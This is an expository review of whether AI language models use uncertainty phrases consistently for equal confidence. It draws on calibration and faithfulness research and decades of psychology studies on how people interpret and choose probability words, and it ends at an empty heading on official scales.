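# Whether an AI model should use the same words for the same level of confidence

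## What it means to use uncertainty phrases consistently

Large language models answer some questions more reliably than others, and their wording often signals how likely an answer is to be right. An uncertainty phrase is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "probably" in "The war probably ended in 1648" or "I think" in "I think the dose is 20 milligrams". Linguists and computer scientists also call it an "epistemic marker" or "hedge". These phrases include verbs ("think", "believe"), modal verbs ("might", "must") and adverbs ("probably", "certainly"), and they can express strong confidence as well as doubt. Speakers tend to prefer words to percentages, while listeners tend to prefer numbers.

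A listener can work out the odds a speaker means by "probably" only if the speaker uses the word for roughly the same odds each time. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that an AI model should use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation. They model this requirement on human speakers, who differ from one another in what they mean by "probably" but are usually consistent in their own use of it.

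### A speaker's habit as a rule

A speaker who uses uncertainty phrases consistently describes similar likelihoods with similar phrases across conversations, subjects and wordings of a question. The choice of phrase depends mostly on the likelihood and little on anything else, such as the subject, the stakes or the listener's rank.

Nobody follows such a rule exactly, so a more realistic version gives the probability that a speaker will use each phrase at each likelihood. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) measured this kind of rule in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*. They showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and asked them to complete a sentence about the chance of drawing a red one, without using numbers. Each phrase had a range of likelihoods where people used it most, and its use declined gradually on either side.

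The study compared two accounts of this pattern. On the threshold account, a phrase has a cut-off, so "a good chance" is true whenever the odds exceed one half. On the prototype account, a phrase has a best-fitting value and fits less well the further the odds are from it. With the addition of a speaker who picks the phrase most likely to lead the listener to the right number, the threshold account predicted held-out participants' answers about as well as the prototype account did. People's use of a phrase can therefore vary gradually with the odds even if its meaning has an exact cut-off. Someone who describes a 70% chance as "likely" on Monday and "a good chance" on Tuesday may also be consistent, if they follow one unchanged rule that uses each phrase a fixed proportion of the time for those odds. They become inconsistent if those proportions change with the context.

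When a question is about drawing marbles at random, the experimenter knows the probability of each outcome. A model's answer about when a war ended is either right or wrong, so researchers need a substitute for the probability. They use either the share of similar answers that are correct or an estimate of how confident the model is. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from this choice.

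### Four properties

Phrase consistency is one of four properties that a speaker's uncertainty phrases can have. Another is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, so that claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Applying it to words requires a phrase scale, a table that gives each phrase a number or range. Faithfulness is the match between stated confidence and internal confidence, meaning how sure the model is by an estimate that does not rely on its own report. It does not depend on whether the answer is right. Agreement with readers means that they take from a phrase the same likelihood that the speaker attaches to it. This is hard to achieve. For the sentence "I believe the answer is apple", *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) treats both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings.

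Any one of the four can occur without the others. For example, four people might each answer equal numbers of history and medical questions and hand out a card stating what they mean by "likely". Their readers ignore the card and rely on their own understanding of the word.

| Speaker | "Likely" on the card | How sure the speaker is when using it | Share of those answers that are right | What readers take it to mean | Only property present |
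|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 90% in both subjects | 50% | 80% | Phrase consistency |
| Ben | 70% | 50% in history, 95% in medicine | 70% | 55% | Calibration |
| Cleo | 60% in history, 90% in medicine | 60% in history, 90% in medicine | 40% | 75% | Faithfulness |
| Dan | 70% | 50% in history, 95% in medicine | 40% | 70% | Agreement with readers |

Ben would pass a check of his accuracy even though his "likely" is unrelated to what he thinks. Cleo reports her state of mind exactly but misleads everyone who has not studied her card. However, if a speaker uses a single card for all subjects and is faithful in every answer, their phrases are consistent, because each word always goes with the same degree of confidence. If that confidence is also calibrated, the words are too.

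Ada is the most interesting case for AI. Her "likely" is wrong by her own card, but it is wrong in the same way everywhere, so anyone who keeps a record of her answers can learn to translate it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, argue that a model's phrases could be useful on these terms even if they depart from human usage. They measure marker confidence, the share of answers containing a given phrase that are correct, in one dataset. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, make a parallel case with a model that might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is high. Their measure, marker internal confidence, is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses the phrase. (Both teams found that these private codes drift from one set of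 questions to another.)

Other measures combine whether a model uses uncertainty phrases consistently with whether it uses them the way readers understand them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score the faithfulness of a response as 1 minus the average gap between the model's internal confidence in each claim and the decisiveness with which it states the claim. They define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give the claim judging by the wording alone. A model that hedged at random would score badly, and so would one that used phrases consistently but with unusual meanings.

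Phrase consistency is also easy to achieve on its own. A model that attached "likely" to every claim would use the same phrase for the same level of confidence in every context. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make a similar point about calibration. A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones, which they call discrimination. A test of phrase consistency therefore means little unless the phrases also separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

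### One word in two subjects

Suppose a model uses "likely" in 100 answers about history, of which 60 are right, and in 100 answers about medicine, of which 90 are right. Then 150 of the 200 answers are right, or 75%. If the phrase scale puts "likely" at 75%, the word is perfectly calibrated over the two subjects combined, but it overstates the odds by 15 points for someone who asks only about history and understates them by 15 points for someone who asks only about medicine.

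The error misleads readers about which answers to check. A reader who double-checks any claim with less than a 70% chance of being right will check nothing here, and will accept 40 wrong history answers that she should have checked by her own standard. A stricter reader with a cut-off of 80% will check all 200, and waste half the effort on medical answers that already met the standard. The Brier score measures the loss in accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Reading every "likely" as 0.75 gives a score of 0.1875, while reading it as 0.6 in history and 0.9 in medicine gives 0.165. The difference is the square of 0.15, the gap between 0.75 and the accuracy in each subject.

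The 75% also depends on the mix of questions users ask. With 300 medical answers and 100 on history, and the same accuracy in each subject as before, the pooled figure rises to 82.5%. A word that seemed well calibrated would then seem too cautious, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

Numerical confidence scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong within particular groups of answers. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example of four answers that all carry a confidence of 0.8 but have true chances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, but the first two average 0.65 and the last two average 0.95. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, so that the two errors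 cancel. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap.

Dividing by subject may not be enough. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at computer-security answers with confidence scores between 70% and 80%, after correcting the scores subject by subject. The scores seemed sound, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of answers were right when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although confidence was almost the same in both groups.

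The counts in the history and medicine example have at least three possible explanations. First, the model's internal confidence may be 60% for the history answers and 90% for the medical ones, and its rule for choosing phrases may change with the subject, so that a medical claim at 60% would have got "possibly". This is a failure of phrase consistency. Second, the model may apply the same rule and have 75% internal confidence in both subjects, but that confidence is too high for history and too low for medicine. In this case the wording matches the model's confidence, but the confidence is miscalibrated. Third, the model may use "likely" for everything between 60% and 90% in every subject, with the history answers at the bottom of that range and the medical ones at the top. The rule is then consistent, but "likely" covers too wide a range to show the difference.

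The fixes also differ: a steadier choice of words, better self-assessment, or a finer vocabulary. A fair comparison takes answers from both subjects with the same internal confidence and checks whether they get the same phrase. Accuracy counts can't show which fix is needed, and neither can a phrase's average internal confidence alone, because harder questions can lower that average even when the rule for choosing phrases stays the same.

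### Estimating internal confidence

That comparison needs a way to measure how sure a model is without relying on what it says about its own confidence. The usual method makes use of the randomness in how language models choose their words, which can lead them to answer the same question differently. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that the agreement among a model's repeated answers correlated with its accuracy, which suggests that agreement can be used to estimate uncertainty.

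Yona and colleagues turned this into a procedure for single claims. Suppose a model, asked when Barack Obama was born, answers "1961". The researchers put the question to it 20 more times, and a second model acting as judge counts the new answers that contradict the first. "August 4, 1961" does not contradict it; "1962" and "Probably 1955" do. Internal confidence is then

conf = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ number of new answers),

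so 6 contradictions in 20 give 0.70. On 100 examples, scores from the judge correlated at 0.97 with scores from the authors' own labels. Liu and Cohan apply the same idea sentence by sentence before averaging over each phrase.

An estimate from 20 answers is rough. If the true rate of agreement is 70%, chance typically moves the result by about 10 percentage points either way (the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10). Averaging over many sentences reduces this error, but the estimate for any one sentence is still rough.

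A more serious limit is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all match the original wrong answer in meaning. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, as a way to detect errors. On science questions answered by the open model Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 at separating right answers from ordinary errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 0.46 at separating them from self-consistent errors. In their tests, larger models made fewer ordinary errors but not fewer self-consistent ones. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% drew the same consistent error from Llama 3.1 70B, so a second model can catch some of the errors that resampling misses.

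Newer models also repeat their errors across samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra samples unanimously supported four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet, including a false origin for the ambulance. Reasoning, the working-out that many recent models write before answering, seems to make repetition more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, with everything else unchanged, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning on, that chance rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the net harm to majority voting was small. Still, 80%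 agreement among samples may not indicate the same chance of being correct in both modes.

How much this matters depends on whether the goal is faithfulness or calibration. Agreement among samples measures how consistently the model would give the same answer if asked again. A model that states an error without hedging is faithful if it would repeat that error every time, and Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". But the model is not calibrated, and its faithfulness doesn't help the person who relied on the answer.

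Sampling is also only one way to estimate a model's confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later chose between committing to the answer and abstaining. The reported confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and it was not interchangeable with confidence computed from the probabilities the model gives to its words. Anyone who calls a model faithful should therefore name the confidence estimate it is faithful to.

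### What "across conversations" covers

In the simplest case, a model starts a new session with no record of the words it chose before, so only training or standing instructions can keep its usage consistent. Because its word choice is partly random, a fair test compares how often it uses each phrase for the same level of confidence over many sessions, and does not count one changed word as a fault.

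Rewording a prompt is a cleaner test of consistency, because a paraphrase doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded only the prompt asking for confidence. That alone moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was more sensitive to the wording of the request for confidence than to the wording of the request for an answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, its robustness score was 0.913 when the researchers reworded the request for confidence and 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer. Both studies used numbers, and a model that answers in phrases also has to choose the words.

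Consistency is harder to judge across the turns of a conversation, because the odds may change as users add details, the model asks questions, and the range of possible answers narrows. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration separately at each turn, so that good calibration in opening replies does not mask poor calibration later. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) examines whether a model's confidence rises because it has received more information or merely because the conversation has gone on longer. It also found that models were about as accurate in a long dialogue as when they received the same material in one summary, but their confidence signals behaved very differently. If a patient mentions a new symptom on the third turn, the model may have good reason to change "possibly" to "almost certainly".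 Under a consistent rule, it should keep the same phrase if the patient only asks "are you sure?", because the odds have hardly changed.

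## How consistent people are in their own use of probability words

Psychologists have tested individuals' consistency with probability words in two ways. In one, they gave a person a phrase and asked what number it stands for, which resembles what a reader does. In the other, they showed a probability and asked for a phrase, which is what a speaker does. People are much more consistent in the first task than in the second.

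### From words to numbers

Measuring a person's consistency requires asking them the same thing more than once, and few early studies of probability words did so. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, cite only three that could separate variation within a person from variation between people. In those three, each person gave fairly stable numbers for a phrase, but the numbers differed a good deal between people.

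*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a long review of the field, reports that the meanings of probability words vary far more between people than within one person. This pattern appeared in studies of three very different groups, namely army personnel (Johnson and Huber, 1977), psychology graduate students and faculty (Budescu and Wallsten, 1985), and children aged 9 to 15 (Mullet and Rivet, 1991). Someone who takes "probable" to mean 70% will say something close to 70% when asked again, while another person may say 85% both times.

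People agree most about phrases at the ends of the scale, such as "almost certain", and about phrases for even odds. They agree least about the phrases in between, which speakers need most often.

Group averages can hide disagreement between individuals. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked 115 people about 18 phrases in three ways: the best single number for each phrase, the range of numbers that would suit it, and the phrases that would suit each of 19 numbers from 5% to 95%. The group's pattern of answers was nearly the same whichever way they asked, with average correlations above 0.85, but individuals varied widely in every task. A phrase scale built from such averages can therefore be very stable across surveys and still match few readers' own use of the phrases.

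Some of the disagreement might come from how people handle percentages and have little to do with the words. Rankings avoid this problem because they need no numbers, and Budescu and Wallsten found in 1985 that people also rank phrases in different orders. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues measured how often this happens by showing 20 people pairs of expressions, drawn from seven words running from "impossible" to "certain" and seven percentages. Participants chose the expression that meant the higher probability in one session and the lower in the other, with an average of nine days between sessions. The researchers then compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and falls with each pair of items that swaps places.

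Each person's two rankings of the seven words correlated at 0.905 on average, and different people's rankings correlated at between 0.80 and 0.83. Seven words form 21 pairs, and each swapped pair lowers the correlation by 2/21, so a person typically ordered one pair differently the second time and two pairs differently from someone else. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is much smaller for these rankings than for the number tasks. This is partly because the seven words span the whole scale, so any two people should agree on most pairs. But it also suggests that people disagree more about how far apart the words are than about their order.

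### From chances to words

Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) asked 20 people to describe chances in words. The chances were shown on spinners, circles divided into two coloured sectors with a pointer that stops at random. People estimate the odds in such displays very accurately by eye, so the experimenter knows what chance a participant has in mind without mentioning a number. The participants judged 11 spinners six times and used 111 different phrases between them.

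*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes research that measured how consistently each person used probability phrases for chances shown on spinners. The wider the range of chances a person described with the same phrase, the greater the variation within that person. This variation was larger on average for words than for numerical answers. In about half the cases, it also exceeded the variation between people, whereas translating words into numbers produced more variation between people than within them.

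The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose Eva always uses "likely" for chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, and Finn always uses it for 70%, 80% and 90%. When an experimenter asks what number "likely" stands for, Eva always says 70% and Finn always says 80%, so all the variation is between people. The experimenter then shows them spinners and records which ones they call "likely". The chances each person calls "likely" have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, but the two people's averages have a standard deviation of only 5 points. Variation within a person now exceeds variation between people, even though neither person's habits have changed.

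In the translation task, a person gives a single best value, which is easy to repeat. The speaking task shows the full range of chances for which the person finds a word good enough, and several phrases can fit the same chance. Someone who accepts "likely", "probable" and "a good chance" for a 70% spinner can translate each of them the same way every time and still switch among them when speaking. People are therefore more consistent in reading probability words than in choosing them.

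The 1988 result doesn't show whether speakers changed what they meant by a word between rounds, which is the inconsistency that matters for phrase consistency. A speaker whose "likely" always covers the same wide range could show the same variance as one whose "likely" covers only a few points but shifts between rounds. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare the spinners that each person called "likely" in the early rounds with those in the later ones.

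People also differ in which phrases they choose, which a comparison of how two people use the same phrase would miss. Budescu and Wallsten's review describes several other experiments in which people used many different phrases. In one, forty forecasters used 148 phrases for 11 chances of drawing a coloured ball from an urn. In another, 20 people used an average of more than 35 expressions for the uncertainty of 45 real-world events. In a third, many participants used over 30 phrases even though the researchers had asked them to keep to 15. Someone who uses 35 expressions for 45 events rarely repeats one, so listeners have little chance to learn what any of them means, and researchers have little data for measuring consistency.

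People also vary in how they use numbers, though less than in how they use words. In the 1988 experiment, people gave the same numerical answer to more than one spinner. Shapiro and Wallsten (1994) found that people treat percentages as having a range of plausible meanings, though a narrower one than for words. When Mullet and Rivet asked children to rate sentences about classmates' chances of passing or failing at school, the ratings varied about as much for phrases like "one-in-four chance" as for "doubtful". The standard for consistent use of probability words should therefore be how consistently people use numbers.

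### How well a word fits each chance

A best value and a range each capture only part of what a phrase means to someone. Budescu and Wallsten use a fuller description called a membership function, which gives every probability a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase describes it. A score of 0 means that the phrase does not describe that probability at all, and a score of 1 means that the probability is an ideal example. For an imaginary speaker, "likely" might look like this:

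| Chance | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.6, but they are not probabilities and need not sum to 1. The best single value for the word is 70%, which has the highest score. An alternative is the average of the chances weighted by their scores, (0.5 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) ÷ 2.6, or about 73%. The average is higher because the word fits chances above 70% better than chances equally far below it.

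The range depends on how good a fit the speaker demands. If any score above 0 will do, "likely" runs from 60% to 90% among the chances in the table. With a cut-off of 0.5 it runs from 60% to 80%, and with a cut-off of 1 it covers only 70%. The same person can therefore answer "60 to 80%" to one question and "70%" to another without changing what the word means to them. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that few participants gave a range when experiments made it optional because a single best value takes less work. A stable number in the translation task is therefore weak evidence of how wide a range the word covers.

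A membership function shows how well a phrase fits each likelihood, while the curves that van Tiel and colleagues measured with their vases of marbles show how often people use each phrase at each likelihood. The imaginary speaker's "likely" fits an 80% chance quite well, with a score of 0.8, but they may never use it there if "very likely" scores 0.95.

Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, measured these functions by having 20 graduate students judge five phrases each. In one method, the students saw a phrase and a spinner and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described the chance of landing on yellow. In another, they saw a phrase and two spinners and moved the arrow towards the spinner that the phrase described better, moving it further the more confident they were.

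The second method turns comparisons into scores. Suppose the phrase is "likely" and the spinners show 50%, 60% and 70%. The student places the arrow nine tenths of the way from the 50% spinner to the 70% spinner, and seven tenths of the way from the lower to the higher spinner in each of the other two pairs. Doubling each position and subtracting 1 gives the preferred spinner's advantage, which is 0.8 in the first pair and 0.4 in each of the others. The other spinner in each pair gets the same figure with a minus sign, and a spinner compared with itself gets 0. Averaging each spinner's three figures gives −0.4 for 50%, 0 for 60% and 0.4 for 70%. Shifting and stretching these averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, as in the table. A score of 0 means only that the spinner is the worst fit among those shown, because the method can't establish that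 a phrase doesn't fit a chance at all.

The students did this twice, usually a day or two apart. The correlation between a student's scores in the two sessions averaged 0.86, and it was the same for the direct ratings. Students differed so much from one another that Rapoport and colleagues considered it meaningless to average their functions. For "likely" and "probable", 20 of the 40 functions rose to a peak and then fell, and 17 kept rising up to the highest chance shown, 95%. So some students thought "likely" fit a 95% chance best, while others thought it fit a lower chance better. "Very" strengthened a phrase for nearly everyone, but "rather" had no consistent effect. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that "rather" may soften a phrase for some people and strengthen it for others.

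In an earlier study, *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) also asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could represent. The median gap between the two was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", but more than 0.5, over half the scale, for "possible". Hamm (1991) asked 65 people a similar question about 19 phrases. The median gap was above 0.1 for 14 phrases and 0 for only three: "absolutely impossible", "toss-up" and "absolutely certain".

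These widths depend partly on how they are measured. When Rapoport and colleagues compared the two procedures, direct ratings gave a wider function than paired comparisons in 52 of 100 cases and a narrower one in about a dozen. The paired comparisons also agreed better with a simple ranking of the spinners, so the direct ratings probably made the words look vaguer than they were. The order of the phrases by vagueness is more reliable than any particular width, and "possible" is certainly vaguer than "almost certain".

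Membership functions predict more than how people fill in scales. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues timed how quickly people decided which of two expressions meant the higher probability. A model that used the participants' membership functions predicted these times 70% better than one without them. In a 1990 experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, some participants acted as forecasters and described the chances in lotteries, and others bid for those lotteries. The bidders' functions gave the forecaster's phrase a perfect score at the intended chance in 23% of cases, and a higher score than any other phrase in another 27%. So in about half the cases the bidder would have thought the forecaster's word at least as good as any other the forecaster used, and in the rest the bidder would have preferred a different one. Budescu and Wallsten call this level of agreement remarkable, given how varied the forecasters'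 vocabularies were.

### Letting people choose their own scale

If people use probability phrases fairly consistently but differently from one another, one solution is to let each person choose a short list of phrases and say what each one means. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, tested this with 21 people, who judged whether almanac-style general-knowledge statements were true. Each person's list had to include "certain", "toss-up" and "impossible", plus eight phrases from a menu of 64 that together covered the whole scale. The group selected 60 different phrases, of which only 8 appeared on more than five lists and 20 appeared on just one.

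The researchers then compared judgments in each person's own scaled phrases with numerical judgments. The probability scores, which measure how close the stated chances come to what turns out to be true, were virtually identical for words and numbers, and so were the components of the scores. In both cases, judgments of a statement and its opposite also added up to about 100%. A speaker can therefore use words without losing accuracy, if the words come from a short list and readers know what probability the speaker means by each one.

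People were more overconfident with words than with numbers. This can happen even when calibration scores match, because the scores square each gap between stated chance and accuracy, which removes the direction that overconfidence depends on. Suppose that, with numbers, a person's 60% claims are right 65% of the time and their 80% claims 75% of the time. Each gap is 5 points, but one is too cautious and the other too bold, so they cancel out. With words, claims that mean 60% and 80% might be right 55% and 75% of the time. The squared gaps are the same, but both claims are too bold by 5 points.

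The study also found that people used the middle of the scale more often with numbers than with words. This may explain part of the difference in overconfidence, because someone who answers "50%" to a true-or-false question can't be overconfident.

The result is better evidence that people are consistent when they use a key they wrote themselves than that they are consistent in natural speech. The participants had 11 phrases in front of them and had just decided what each one meant, whereas people who choose words freely use three times as many phrases and write no key. The experiment also used only one type of question, and a key that works for almanac facts may not work for medical advice. A key that someone writes on the day of the test also may not describe how they use the words a year later.

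### From spinners to ordinary speech

Spinner experiments remove one source of inconsistency in everyday speech, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. Budescu and Wallsten describe the precision of an opinion by the finest series of spinners in which a person could place it. Someone who has flipped a coin many times might place the chance of heads between two neighbouring spinners in a series of 99 steps. A weather forecaster judging whether noon will be warmer than 75°F might be unwilling to go finer than fifths, placing the chance between 60% and 80%. If the forecaster says "likely" in the morning and "a good chance" in the afternoon, either the opinion or the choice of words may have changed. With a spinner, only the choice of words can change, so researchers can isolate the rule for choosing phrases, but the experiments probably make people seem more consistent than they are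 in conversation.

Memory may have a similar effect. Rapoport and colleagues' sessions were a day or two apart, and the participants judged the same five phrases many times in each. Someone who remembered how they treated "probable" in one session could do the same in the next without having a lasting habit. None of these experiments followed people for months, which is how long a patient might take to learn what a doctor means by "unlikely".

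The participants also had nobody to persuade, reassure or impress. In conversation, a phrase can convey how much the speaker knows and how good their evidence is, as well as a probability. Speakers may also gain or lose by sounding sure. In the 1993 study, changing how people were paid for their judgments affected how often they used each part of the scale and how overconfident they were, with both words and numbers. A doctor worried about a lawsuit or a salesman on commission faces much stronger incentives.

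Finally, Budescu and Wallsten point out that people given a bare list of words may supply their own setting, so that one person reads "likely" with rain in mind and another with surgery in mind. The subject under discussion can change what a phrase means to the same person, so some of the differences between people in these studies might come from the settings they imagined. Each participant would still look consistent if they imagined the same setting every time.

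## How context changes probability words, and whether official scales prevent it

Most of the experiments described so far presented phrases on their own or next to a spinner. In ordinary use, a phrase describes a particular event, and listeners usually already have some idea of how likely that event is. When psychologists kept the phrase the same and changed the event, readers took the phrase to mean quite different odds. Several public bodies try to prevent this with official phrase scales, which researchers have tested on thousands of readers.

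### How common the event is

The base rate of an event is how common it is before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, ran two experiments on whether base rates affect how people read a forecast. In one, students read matched forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, as judged by a separate group. For example, readers took "probable" to mean a higher chance of snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. Across nine phrases, the base rate changed readings by more than 11 percentage points on average. The effect was strong for high-probability phrases such as "likely" and neutral ones such as "possible", but much weaker for low-probability phrases such as "improbable".

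The other experiment tested professional weather forecasters, whose field already defines the words. The US National Weather Service allows "chance" in a rain forecast only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. The researchers asked the forecasters to interpret the same word in medical statements. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% in a statement that a soccer player's twisted ankle might be a sprain and not a fracture, but 18% in a statement that a flu shot might have life-threatening effects. The second figure is in the range that the service reserves for "slight chance".

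Budescu and Wallsten take this as strong evidence that nobody can legislate the meanings of words. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a definition learned for one subject did not carry over to another. It did not test whether the forecasters would have kept to 30–50% for rain. It also had them interpret other people's statements, whereas their job is to choose the words. Even for the flu shot, "chance" kept some of its meaning, since 18% is far above the real risk.

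The students' answers looked like an average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate. Suppose a phrase means 70% on its own, and readers give this a weight of 0.8 and the base rate 0.2. The phrase would then mean 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72% for an event with a base rate of 80%, and 60% for one with a base rate of 20%. But the group averages would be the same if four readers in five ignored the base rate and the fifth ignored the phrase. Shapiro and Wallsten (1994) had the same people judge both the base rates and the phrases, and concluded that the apparent averaging may have come from pooling people who answered in different ways. They also found that base rates affect how people read numerical forecasts too.

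Some readers may be giving their own opinion of the event instead of reporting what the speaker meant. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, political forecasters translated 14 phrases into numbers, first in isolation and then within paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. They disagreed more about most of the phrases in context. Beyth-Marom suggested that they might have imposed their own judgments on the events or been influenced by the importance of the outcomes. The paragraphs also contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", which each reader had to interpret.

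### Severity and other features of the event

Weber and Hilton (1990) reused some of the medical scenarios and asked people to judge what the phrase meant and how severe and how common each event was. They found the base-rate effect again, and also found that people took phrases to imply higher probabilities when the consequences were worse. The two effects are hard to separate because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so severity raises a reading while rarity lowers it. Budescu and Wallsten think this could explain why Merz and colleagues (1991) found that the numbers people gave for some expressions fell as the outcomes became more severe. Sutherland and colleagues (1991) found that cancer patients read phrases about side effects of a blood transfusion similarly whether the side effect was illness or death. The evidence that severity matters is therefore weaker than the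 evidence on base rates.

Whether the outcome is good or bad also affects how people interpret probability words. The children in Mullet and Rivet's study gave 24 French expressions higher values, on average, in predictions that a classmate would pass than in predictions that a classmate would fail. Cohen and Wallsten (1992) found a similar pattern with lotteries, where most people took most words to mean a higher probability when the event brought a gain than when it brought a loss. These findings do not contradict the result on severity, which compares bad outcomes with worse ones.

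The number of possible outcomes also affects what probability words mean. Tsao and Wallsten (1994) found that "even chance" fitted 50% best when there were two outcomes and 25% best when there were four. People seem to judge whether a chance is high or low against a neutral point of one divided by the number of outcomes. They might call a candidate with a 40% chance "likely" to win against nine others but not against one.

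These experiments tested readers, but whether phrases are used consistently depends on speakers. The closest test of speakers is Gonzales and Frenck-Mestre (1993). Its short French scenarios usually kept an event's objective probability the same but varied the kind of information given about it, such as the base rate or a trend. Participants' choice of words changed more than their choice of numbers. Budescu and Wallsten caution that only a fraction of the results were statistically significant, and that participants rated a few phrases supplied by the researchers rather than choosing their own. Even so, the finding suggests that speakers may describe the same probability differently depending on how they arrived at it.

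### The proposal to standardise the words

One solution is to agree on a short list of phrases and fix what each one means. Mosteller and Youtz (1990) made the best-known case for this in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*. They collected average numerical meanings for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly across occupations, instructions and contexts, which suggested to them that the words could be codified. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. They also reviewed evidence that average meanings had stayed stable over 20 years, and that context and translation had only mild effects.

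Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance between a phrase and the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%, and if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%. Mosteller's earlier paper with Reagan and Youtz, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that phrases built on "probable" and those built on "likely" were interchangeable in numerical meaning, so a list could use one of the two words with modifiers and drop the other.

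Other researchers proposed their own scales. Beyth-Marom sorted 19 terms into seven ranges, Kadane (1990) proposed 11 terms for 11 intervals, and Hamm suggested one best term for each of 19 intervals. Designers of expert systems, an early kind of AI program, used similar lists. RUM and the medical program MILORD each had nine terms.

Budescu and Wallsten argue that a standard scale is feasible only if people can suppress the meanings they normally attach to the words, and if the words keep the same meaning in every context where the scale applies. They regard the forecasters' answers about ankles and flu shots as the only direct evidence on whether people can suppress normal meanings, and those answers suggest that they have difficulty doing so. The experiments on base rates, severity and the number of outcomes are evidence that the words' meanings change with context.

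The two sides disagree partly about how much variation a scale can tolerate. Mosteller and Youtz studied group averages, which can be stable even when individuals disagree. An 11-point shift between rare and common events also matters more when the bands are narrow. A reader who starts in the middle of a 25-point band for "likely" will still be inside it after the shift, but the same shift will usually take a reader out of a "very likely" band that covers only the top 10 points of the scale.

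The psychologist Teigen makes a different objection, that probability words carry meanings besides probability. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, describe an example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A scale could assign both phrases to the same band and still not stop them from leading patients to opposite decisions.

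### Three official scales

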